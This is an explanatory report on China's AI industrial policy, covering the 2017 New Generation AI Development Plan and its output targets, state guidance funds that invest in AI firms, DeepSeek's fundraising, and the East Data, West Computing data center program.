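# China's AI industrial policy: the 2017 development plan and state compute programs

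## What the 2017 plan set out and how it is carried out

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan"). Its main goal was for China to become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Ministries, provinces and cities have since written their own plans under it, and the state has added public investment funds, a national network of data centers and pressure on companies to buy Chinese AI chips. All of this is industrial policy, which is the government's use of money, purchasing, rules or infrastructure to change which industries grow.

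The usual economic defense of industrial policy starts with knowledge spillovers. A company that finds a cheaper way to train a model bears the full cost of the research, while its rivals can read the paper or hire the staff. Kyle Chan (2026) notes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek devised a more efficient form of attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh the relevance of earlier words, and that its competitor Z.ai adopted it. Because the inventor keeps only part of the benefit, it does less research than would be best for the country as a whole, and a subsidy can make up some of the difference.

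Coordination is a separate problem. Few developers write software for a chip that few people own, and the lack of software keeps buyers away. A government can get both started by funding both. A chip factory also turns out fewer faulty chips as it gains experience, so a newcomer has to sell at a loss for some time before it can compete. This justifies public money only if lenders won't wait long enough to be repaid from the newcomer's later profits, or if other firms learn from its experience without paying. Otherwise, the newcomer could borrow to cover its early losses.

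The case against the policy is that officials cannot tell which technology will succeed, and they get much of their information from companies that want funding. Their mistakes also tend to last, because an official who championed a failing project has a strong incentive to keep it alive, while a private investor would eventually stop funding it. And when the central government names a favored industry, everyone invests in it. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build data centers to meet official targets, often without regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid.

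In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) take a middle position. They credit the Chinese system with impressive gains in technology and manufacturing scale, but warn that growing centralization may suppress the local experiments that produced the earlier gains. They also find that Beijing has moved from direct spending toward mandates, which shift the cost to companies and banks, where it is hard to measure. China's planners concede part of the criticism in the current five-year plan (available in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*), where they promise to tackle "vicious competition" and to improve the procedures for starting and ending industrial policies.

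### The text of the plan

The State Council divided the work into three steps, each with an output target for the "core" AI industry and a much larger one for related industries (translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017).

| By | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
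| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation center | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan's targets for the core AI industry imply growth of slightly more than 20 percent a year from 2020 to 2030. The plan does not define "core" or "related", which matters when officials later report results.

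One of the plan's four basic principles is "Market-Dominant". Under this principle, companies choose the technical approach and lead on commercial product standards, while the government handles planning, policy support, security, market regulation and ethics rules. In the preceding principle, the plan describes the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings as an advantage, but it does not explain how the two principles fit together.

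The plan has no budget, either in total or for any single program. The State Council told departments to use existing funds and facilities, and to draw in private capital through venture funds, public-private partnerships and tax breaks. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the new element was directing an existing system of government venture funds toward AI.

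The plan organizes research under a formula its drafters called "1+N". The "1" is a new national megaproject for basic theory and shared technologies. The "N" covers other national research programs, in fields such as chips, brain science, quantum computing and robotics, which were to include work on AI. Much of the plan therefore consists of instructions to programs that already had their own funding and managers.

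The council claimed world leadership in speech and image recognition but admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things. For chips, the plan leans toward brain-inspired designs, which imitate how biological neurons work, though it also lists ordinary neural network processors. The passage on high-performance computing infrastructure is one sentence in the main text and three in a box. It calls for stronger supercomputing and cloud centers and a new generation of supercomputers, but gives no capacity figure. The national data center program came only in 2022.

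### From Beijing to the provinces

To carry out a plan like this, ministries first break it into tasks that someone can check. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees electronics, software and telecoms, did so within five months. Its action plan for 2018–2020, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), sets many numerical targets. By 2020, Chinese speech recognition should reach an average accuracy of 96 percent. Face recognition systems should identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex scenes, and translation between Chinese and English should be over 85 percent accurate. Chips for data centers should perform 128 trillion calculations per second, and more than one trillion per watt of power. Smart televisions should make up more than 90 percent of the television market, though this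 target measures little about AI.

MIIT named no new sum of money either. It pointed to existing state funds and encouraged local governments to spend more.

After 2017, Singer and Sheehan report, local governments drew up their own AI strategies, built research parks and used subsidies to attract companies and skilled workers, each hoping to become a national hub. Local governments still make such plans. Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast, plans to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, built on heavy industry in Shenyang and technology firms in Dalian. Beijing is aiming for over 550 billion yuan in 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026).

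Local leaders in China carry out the plan largely to advance their careers. Their superiors in the Communist Party appoint them and promote them partly on visible results, such as a research park or a large output figure. Singer and Sheehan describe state-owned companies and local governments rushing to buy and promote AI applications after 2017 to show that they could advance the leadership's priorities. They saw the same rush in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The arrangement is fast because Beijing doesn't have to issue detailed orders, but it can also leave the country with too many half-used data centers, since every province responds to the same plan.

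Companies respond to a milder form of the same pressure. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in DigiChina that the state uses subsidies and government purchasing to make following national priorities the cheapest choice for firms, rather than telling them which models to build.

### The 2025 output target

Li Lecheng, the MIIT minister, put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, with over 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). On paper, that is three times the plan's target for 2025 and already above its target for 2030.

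In mid-December 2025, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported a forecast of that total from a research institute under MIIT. Less than two weeks later, Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported that a national industry conference had given the total only as above 1 trillion. The two statements are consistent, but they look more like rounded estimates than figures from a settled statistical series.

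The State Council did not say in 2017 what the core AI industry included, so nobody can check whether later figures use the same definition. City figures suggest that officials still don't all count the same things. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half the national total, which implies about 700 billion for the whole country. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that the city's AI industry passed 550 billion yuan in 2025 after growing by more than 30 percent, which implies roughly 420 billion in 2024. The two cities' combined 2024 figures exceed the national total even before Shenzhen and Hangzhou are counted, presumably because Shanghai includes more kinds of business.

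"Scale" is a loose measure, so the AI figure should not be compared with GDP. In Chinese industry announcements, the term often means sales, which would count a chip once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the server. For the digital economy as a whole, China's statisticians publish value added, which subtracts what a company buys from other companies. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) gives 14.1 trillion yuan for 2024, or 10.5 percent of GDP.

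Even if the definitions matched, the plan might not have caused the growth. Demand for AI rose sharply around the world after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese firms would have sold more AI even without a target. Some of the growth may also be existing business relabeled as AI, since cities want large totals and companies want the AI label. Even the investment boom of 2017 is hard to credit to the plan. Singer and Sheehan note that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, but the council released the plan more than halfway through that year. Showing that the plan had an effect would require comparing companies or regions that received support with similar ones that did not.

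### Whether the planners missed language models

A common criticism is that the planners of 2017 backed the wrong kind of AI, and much in the text supports it. The breakthroughs the council listed for 2030 are in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence (pooling the work of many people or machines), but not in language. MIIT's chip targets name the neural networks standard at the time but not the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders then understood AI mainly through specific uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. ChatGPT shocked those leaders five years into the plan.

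But the council also called for "data-driven cognitive computing models with natural language understanding at the core". It made natural language processing one of eight key technologies and listed unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabeled data, among the problems to solve. The field went roughly in that direction. MIIT wanted far more public training data, including text dialogues.

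The plan listed language but did not mark it as the item that would matter most. The drafters also did not anticipate that progress would come from training one general model on enormous amounts of text with enormous amounts of computing power, and the plan's thin passage on computing looks worst in light of that. It would be harsh to blame them much, since Google researchers had published the transformer only in June 2017, weeks before the council finished its text on 8 July, and few people anywhere saw what it would lead to. Still, the plan is a fairly clear example of the information problem. It avoided leaving out an important branch of AI by naming nearly all of them, but this also meant it gave little help in choosing among them.

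### From output targets to adoption

The aims have since moved from producing AI toward using it. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to every province and ministry. The main targets in CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), are adoption rates. New-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The council did not explain what these are percentages of. The devices include phones, computers, cars and watches, so ordinary replacement of old phones could account for part of the increase.

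The policy was then passed down in the same way as the 2017 plan. A follow-up for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (CSET translation), sets its own targets, including 1,000 benchmark enterprises and three to five general-purpose large models used deeply in manufacturing.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's general economic plan for 2026–2030, came out in March 2026. Writing for DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. A Caixin commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), nonetheless found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both readings are reasonable. AI appears throughout the sections on science, industry, consumption, public services and government, and swarm intelligence is still on the list of technologies to encourage.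 But the table of main indicators in EUCLERA's translation has no target for AI output. The closest target is for the core digital economy to reach 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030, which the planners class as "anticipatory" and not binding.

Chan put the shift more strongly in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. He argued that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that raises productivity in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. In his view, they are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. He acknowledged that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI.

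The policy documents mostly support his view, although the new five-year plan does call for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* says the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023, and cautions that the Chinese phrase does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI" in English. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention general AI. It is left for researchers to explore, while officials have deadlines for AI adoption.

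It is harder to know how far China's focus on AI adoption is a preference. Chan lists scarce computing power and capital among the reasons for China's approach. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A government whose companies cannot match that spending has good reason to define success as adoption, whether or not it would do so with more chips.

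## How government guidance funds finance AI firms

A guidance fund is an investment fund that a central or local government sets up to draw other capital into industries it favors. The fund buys stakes in companies instead of giving them subsidies, so the government shares in the profit if they do well. China's first guidance funds date from the early 2000s. They multiplied after 2014, when an amendment to the Budget Law made it harder for local governments to hand out subsidies.

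State money now dominates Chinese venture capital, partly because other investors left. According to Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20 percent in 2023. Tension with the United States explains much of this fall, but Beijing also helped create the gap that state money partly filled. In 2018 it tightened asset management rules, which squeezed the largest source of domestic private funding, and in 2021 it began a campaign against Chinese internet companies. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new contributions to venture funds.

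### The path of one yuan

The Ministry of Finance puts money into the national venture capital guidance fund, which it launched in 2025 with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. The central government sets the priority industries, which include AI, chips, quantum technology and biotechnology, but the national fund's managers rarely choose companies. They put money into three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The regional funds then invest in sub-funds. Private venture capital firms typically run the sub-funds and pick the companies.

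Most guidance funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of their capital from outside investors, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021). Many of these investors are state-owned companies and state banks, although many commentators take the Chinese term for this money, "social capital", to mean private money.

Most funds are limited partnerships, in which a professional general partner formally chooses the investments and the limited partners only supply capital. But the general partner may be a state-owned investment company. Even where the state is formally a limited partner, Wang writes, its representatives may insist on approving every decision, or may veto or select companies.

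Each investor also adds conditions. Local officials often want a reinvestment requirement, which obliges a fund or the companies it backs to bring a set amount of money or activity to the local economy. For example, if a city contributed 100 million yuan at a ratio of 1.5, the sub-fund would have to invest 150 million yuan in that city, even if the best companies were elsewhere. A company may have to open a local office or factory it doesn't need.

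Private managers rely on the redemption clause, which obliges a company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. If an investor puts in 50 million yuan at 8 percent simple interest and the company fails to list within five years, the company owes 70 million yuan, probably when it can least afford to pay. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain such a clause, and that founders are personally liable in roughly two-thirds of cases. Some investors have pursued founders' personal assets. When a company struggles, an investment on these terms works much like a loan, which defeats much of the purpose of buying shares in a risky business.

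National funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years. But local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review, and private fund managers have to repay their own investors. According to Wang, these pressures have often cut a 20-year horizon to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company. Wang bases this on interviews and on the incentives at each level, so it is closer to a rule of thumb than a measured average.

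### How much money there is

By the end of 2024, China had 2,178 guidance funds with 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital. Excluding the funds that build public infrastructure, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion. Committed capital is money that investors have promised but may not have paid in yet, and the funds may not have spent it.

The central government's funds are a small part of the total, though individually much larger than most local funds. The best known is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which invests in chip companies such as the manufacturer SMIC.

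| National fund | Launched | Capital | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip industry |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Chip industry |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chip industry, including AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Early-stage AI companies, from computing and data to robots |
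| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan | Several priority technologies, including AI |

Adding these rows together would double-count some money, because part of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan came from the Big Fund's third phase. The planners hope the venture fund will attract a trillion yuan of regional and private capital over its lifetime. Its regional funds had signed more than 25 deals by the time Wang wrote.

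### What happened to the firms that got the money

Guidance funds mostly invest in other funds, so a list of their direct investments leaves out most of the companies they support. To find these companies, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) follows 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of shareholdings. The paper traces more than 90 percent of the money to companies that produce goods or services. About 73 percent of it had gone through intermediate funds.

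Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. The researchers defined AI firms broadly, searching company registration records for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million in China. They counted more than 20,000 state investments in such firms, many of them indirect. By contrast, the data company PitchBook, cited by Fortune (2026), found fewer than ten AI deals a year by government-linked investors before 2018 and just over 140 in 2025. Much of the $184 billion probably went to businesses that few people would call AI developers.

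State and private funds chose different kinds of firms. Private funds clustered in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread more evenly and had a larger presence in poorer regions. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had on average produced three times as much AI software as state-backed ones. By the end of 2023, software output at the state-backed firms had grown by around 500 percent, faster than at the privately backed firms. Among the 4,115 firms that received both kinds of money, the state invested first in about 71 percent.

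Beraja and colleagues suggest that government funds can spot promising firms that private investors overlook, and that private investors then treat the state's choice as a signal. They found that private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in a firm directly than when state money had arrived through another fund, which suggests that investors responded to the government's choice of firm and not just to its cash. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software. It is less clear whether investors believe the firm is good or expect officials to protect a company that the government partly owns.

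The 500 percent figure can mislead because the state-backed firms started from a low base. For example, a hypothetical company with one software product when a government fund invested and six by 2023 would have grown 500 percent. Another with three products when a private fund invested and 15 by 2023 would have grown only 400 percent, but it would have added 12 products rather than five. Similarly, in the actual data, the privately backed firms still had higher total output in 2023.

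A count of software products also gives a minor app the same weight as a leading language model, and the researchers did not measure financial returns. Their study is descriptive. Fund managers presumably chose firms they expected to grow, and some of those would have grown without the funds' money. The 71 percent figure has the same weakness, because a fund that buys into younger firms will usually arrive first, whether or not anyone follows its lead. The researchers call for more evidence on whether the results justify the money.

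*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It compares cities that had relied heavily on subsidies with other cities after the 2014 change to the Budget Law. The change affected the subsidy-reliant cities most, and they turned to government venture capital more than the others did. This switch drew in private venture capital. Fewer firms started up, but those that did had more registered capital, and the cities gained more patents and citations.

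This is fairly good evidence that funds work better than the subsidies they replaced. It doesn't show that they work better than leaving the money with taxpayers, and it covers all industries, not only AI. Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds tend to invest in mature companies with more registered capital, although the funds' official purpose is to support young ones. This is compatible with the weak software records in the earlier study, because an established manufacturer may have published very little software.

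### Funds that never invested

Studies of companies that received money leave out the funds that never invested. According to Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm, only 26 percent of the country's 1,849 guidance funds had reached their fundraising targets by 2021, and only about a third had made any investments. The best private investment firms can raise money without accepting a local government's conditions, so many funds had to work with weaker partners. Funds in the prosperous east did much better than those in the northeast, where private investors and promising start-ups were scarce.

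In 2016, Guiyang, the capital of the poor southwestern province of Guizhou, helped set up a fund for big data companies. Officials expected it to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Chen Min'er, the politician behind the province's big data strategy, moved to another post in July 2017, and by 2021 Zero2IPO had no record of any investment by the fund. A new leader gets little credit for finishing a predecessor's project. Guizhou also had few start-ups worth backing, because few local businesses needed big data services.

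### Crowding and Wang's defense of it

Elsewhere, too much money is going to the same kind of company. In November 2023, MIIT published guidelines that described humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology, and provinces and cities responded with their own plans and funds. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups building robots and other physical AI systems raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds. More than 150 manufacturers entered the humanoid robot market within two years.

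The number of language models surged in a similar way. By mid-2023, China had at least 130, roughly 40 percent of the world total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called this "a significant waste of resources". The state's role is harder to establish here than with robots, because ChatGPT set off the surge and companies like Alibaba and Tencent could pay for their own models.

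Wang accepts that the system wastes capital, but argues that the country can benefit even when investors lose money. When too many companies compete for the same customers, prices fall and cheap products spread quickly. About 500 electric vehicle ventures emerged in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors were efficient enough to compete almost anywhere, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. In AI, Wang credits the surge of 2023 with cutting the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 percent. Use of models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times that of all of 2024.

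This defense is reasonable if the aim is adoption, as it increasingly is in Beijing. But the price of using AI models also fell sharply outside China as developers found cheaper ways to run them, so crowding can explain only part of the drop in China. The comparison with cars is also weak because a failed copy of a language model leaves behind much less than a failed car company, whose factories and suppliers others can use. Training 130 similar models also tied up AI chips, which US export controls had made hard to replace.

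### The new rules

The General Office of the State Council (2025) tried to curb several of these practices in January 2025. It told governments not to set up funds to attract investment. Such funds had led cities to poach each other's companies. Counties now need approval from a higher level of government to start a fund. Sub-funds should in principle invest directly in projects, which limits the number of layers of funds. Evaluators should not judge a manager on one failed project or one bad year.

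The General Office was much softer on reinvestment requirements, which it only "encouraged" local governments to reduce or drop. The port city of Xiamen issued measures under the new rules in May 2025 (厦门市人民政府办公厅, *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施*, 2025). The city allows some funds to run for up to 12 years, which should help with the short horizons. But it also ranks the private managers of a 5 billion yuan fund partly on how many projects settle locally, and uses the results to decide how much public money they get later. This gives managers much the same reason to invest in Xiamen as a fixed reinvestment ratio would.

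In January 2026, the NDRC and three ministries followed up with rules on where funds may invest (国家发展改革委, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, 2026). The agencies warned against blind herding and duplicate projects, and required each province to list its priority investment areas. Funds that clearly overlap with others in the same area must adjust and then close when their terms end. These rules could reduce duplication within a province, but may do less to reduce it between provinces, since all of them must choose from industries that the central government already encourages.

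The NDRC also banned investments that are equity in name but debt in reality, if they add to a local government's hidden debts. The ban probably leaves most redemption clauses in place, because they typically put the debt on the company or its founder.

### Who paid for the frontier developers

DeepSeek built R1, the model that set off the rush of 2025, without money from guidance funds. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside investment for years. Because Liang wasn't selling shares, the lack of state funding doesn't show that state investors failed to recognize a promising company.

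DeepSeek raised its first outside funding in 2026. Fortune reported in May that the Big Fund would lead the round, but when it closed in June, the largest investor was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in around 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). State-backed investors supplied only 2 percent.

State-backed investors' share of the funding rose to about 27 percent in DeepSeek's second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The round was larger than either of the national funds launched in 2025. The state-backed money came largely from established institutions such as the telecom operator China Mobile and the insurer China Life. The round's investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according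 to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If 27 percent of that stake belongs to state-backed investors, they gained a little under 5 percent of the company.

Unlike DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) accepted money from the investment arms of local governments, including Beijing's and Hangzhou's, before it listed on the stock market. In June 2026 its market value was $95 billion, while DeepSeek's first round valued DeepSeek at $59.2 billion. By November DeepSeek had almost caught up, at $91.7 billion. A Chinese developer could evidently become very valuable with or without state money, but two companies are too few to show whether the money helps.

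DeepSeek also got unusually good terms. In the first round, investors had to leave their money in for five years and give up their voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. Most Chinese founders have to promise to buy out their investors if things go wrong, but Liang could refuse such terms because he had billions of yuan of his own to invest.

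## East Data, West Computing and the national computing network

In 2022 the NDRC launched East Data, West Computing, a program to send computing work from eastern China to data centers in the interior. It has since grown into a plan for a national computing network that would link data centers across China so that work can run wherever capacity is free.

The program was a response to a mismatch between where China's computing capacity was and where its renewable energy was. In 2022 the east had 80 percent of the computing capacity and the west had 70 percent of the renewable energy, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (Irene and Nick, 2026), a ChinaTalk article that criticizes the program. The west also has cheap land and cooler weather. The NDRC hoped that sending data west would bring capital, skilled workers and industry there too.

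### Hubs, clusters and targets

The NDRC chose eight hubs. Four of them, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, are far from the big coastal cities. Three others are in the east and cover the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, which makes the name "West Computing" a little misleading. The last covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the two largest cities in the west. Construction within the hubs is meant to concentrate in ten clusters, such as Qingyang in Gansu.

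The most detailed early targets are in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). MIIT and five other agencies wanted extra review of new projects in any area where servers filled less than half the racks. They also set limits on latency, the delay as data crosses a network. Latency between clusters should be no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the minimum over 1,000 kilometers is 5 milliseconds, and the target allows 7.5. Latency should be no more than 5 milliseconds between important sites within a hub and 1 millisecond between sites in the same city.

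Officials measure a data center's energy efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, which is the total electricity it draws divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Guangdong's new computing plan, as Securities Times reported in November 2026, requires a ratio below 1.2 for new large centers by 2028. Cooling and other overheads must therefore use less than 0.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour of computing. If data centers on the hot southern coast can meet that limit, moving them to a cooler climate would save little more energy.

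### Which work can move

In Wang and Wu (2026), *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, an official working on standards for the network compared it to a highway where remote surgery needs the emergency lane, while film rendering and the training of large models can wait in line. MIIT lists factory control, financial trading, smart grids and cloud gaming among the work that should stay close to its users.

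According to the NDRC, by the end of 2025 data could travel from every province to the eight hubs in under 20 milliseconds. That is too slow for high-frequency trading, but a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so its user would not notice the delay. If latency were the only constraint, much inference (running a model after training) could move west along with training.

Companies are more reluctant than this suggests. In March 2026, a newspaper under MIIT, cited by Irene and Nick, reported that many eastern firms balked at moving their work because of latency. One reason may be that delays add up when only part of a task moves. If a model in Gansu has to query a database in Shanghai 50 times, and each query adds 20 milliseconds, the user waits an extra second.

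Fang Lei, of the computing supplier Jiuzhang, told 中国证券报 (2026) that the annual cost of leasing a fast link had also fallen, from possibly more than a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000, which made it commercially practical to shift work between regions.

### What cheap electricity saves

The NDRC justified the program partly by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. At that share, halving the price of power would cut operating costs by 35 percent, giving operators a strong reason to move west.

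But operating costs leave out the building and the chips. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility, so moving to a region with half-price electricity would cut the total by about 2.5 percent.

A little extra idle time cancels the savings from cheaper western power, because the owner has paid for the chips whether or not they are working. If an eastern center keeps its chips busy 60 percent of the time, a western one with half-price power must keep its chips busy about 58.5 percent of the time to match the eastern center's cost per calculation. If the western chips are busy only 30 percent of the time, each calculation costs nearly twice as much as in the eastern center. Staffing is also a problem. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 percent of China's data center workers were in the north, east and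 south of the country.

Zakaria's 5 percent is one estimate for one size of facility. Electricity would be a larger share in a center full of ordinary servers, which cost far less than AI accelerators, and such centers were more typical of the industry in 2022 than they are now. Operators still care about the power price. A 400-megawatt facility running around the clock uses 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a price cut of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save 350 million yuan a year.

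A better argument for moving computing west is that eastern grids may struggle to supply enough power. Zhang Lin of the China Electricity Council told Yicai in August 2026 that computing would use about 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, around 6 percent of national consumption, after growing by more than 100 billion a year. But this argument favors any place with spare power and a good connection, including some an hour's drive from Beijing.

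### Where the capacity is

China had 1.882 million PFLOPS of "intelligent" computing (the kind built on AI accelerators) at the end of March 2026, 2.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to the NDRC. One PFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations per second. By June the total was 2.185 million, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly one PFLOPS at the 16-bit precision these statistics use, so the June total is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s.

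These national totals measure the chips' peak capacity rather than their actual use. Figures for individual sites need even more care. Yicai reports that a new center at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has a million PFLOPS of computing capacity and 160 megawatts of power. An H100 delivers about one PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and draws about 700 watts, so a million of them would need about 700 megawatts before cooling. Presumably the figure is for planned capacity or for computing at a lower precision.

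China's computing buildout has far exceeded its early targets. In 2023, MIIT set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS (300,000 PFLOPS) of total capacity by 2025, with 35 percent of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for intelligent computing. The growth rate Xinhua gives implies roughly 790 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by June 2025. The two figures may be measured at different numerical precisions, which could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it.

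Much less computing capacity went west than the slogan implied. Irene and Nick use data published by a research institute under MIIT to list the leading provinces and cities in 2025, which were, in order, Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Hebei surrounds Beijing, and Guangdong and Jiangsu are rich coastal provinces. Irene and Nick conclude that most new capacity goes to the cheap outskirts of eastern cities.

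Official sources prefer to cite the eight hubs' share of national intelligent computing capacity, which Wang and Wu report was more than 80 percent in March 2026. That share is consistent with the plan, but it doesn't show whether computing has moved west, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

Inner Mongolia is the best evidence for the program. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. Green electricity costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months a year. But network latency to Beijing is also 5 milliseconds or less, so the region fits Irene and Nick's account almost as well as it fits the NDRC's.

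The east is also still adding computing capacity. Guangdong alone aims for more than 1,000 EFLOPS by 2028, nearly half of the national total in June 2026.

### Idle centers during a shortage

The state-run Science and Technology Daily described a computing center that one western city had built more than 20 kilometers outside town for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. According to Irene and Nick's summary, servers filled less than half the racks and ran at below 30 percent utilization, so the center was doing less than 15 percent of the work it could have done with full racks in full use. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

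The newspaper's national figures cover only the number of projects, with nearly 150 intelligent computing centers operating in late 2024 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Neither the NDRC nor MIIT appears to publish a national utilization rate, so people outside the government can't tell how typical the western center was.

At the same time, large companies say they can't get enough computing power. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that use of the company's models had surged but that the supply of computing power still limited it. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, below its target. Its president said this was because the company for a long time could not buy the AI chips it wanted.

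Some machines sit idle while new ones are being built, partly because the idle machines are often the wrong kind. The MIIT newspaper reported in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing, which is of little use for training a language model. In a June 2026 plan, Chongqing's city government told its officials to raise the utilization of general-purpose computing significantly and also backed a new cluster of at least 10,000 accelerators in Xinjiang.

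The size of a data center also matters, at least for training. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over very fast links, so ten centers with 500 accelerators each can't easily replace one center with 5,000. The smaller centers could still handle inference, since a copy of a model usually fits on a few machines. Scattered sites are therefore a weaker explanation now that so much of the demand comes from people using models.

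Even suitable chips may be hard to use together. Xinhua described "computing islands" that localities had built separately, to different standards. A program written for one maker's accelerator often needs rewriting before it runs well on another's, so customers with deadlines will rent familiar hardware if they can.

The account of the western center relies on project counts from late 2024, and a center that was empty then may well have customers now. By March 2026, people and companies in China were using more than 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026).

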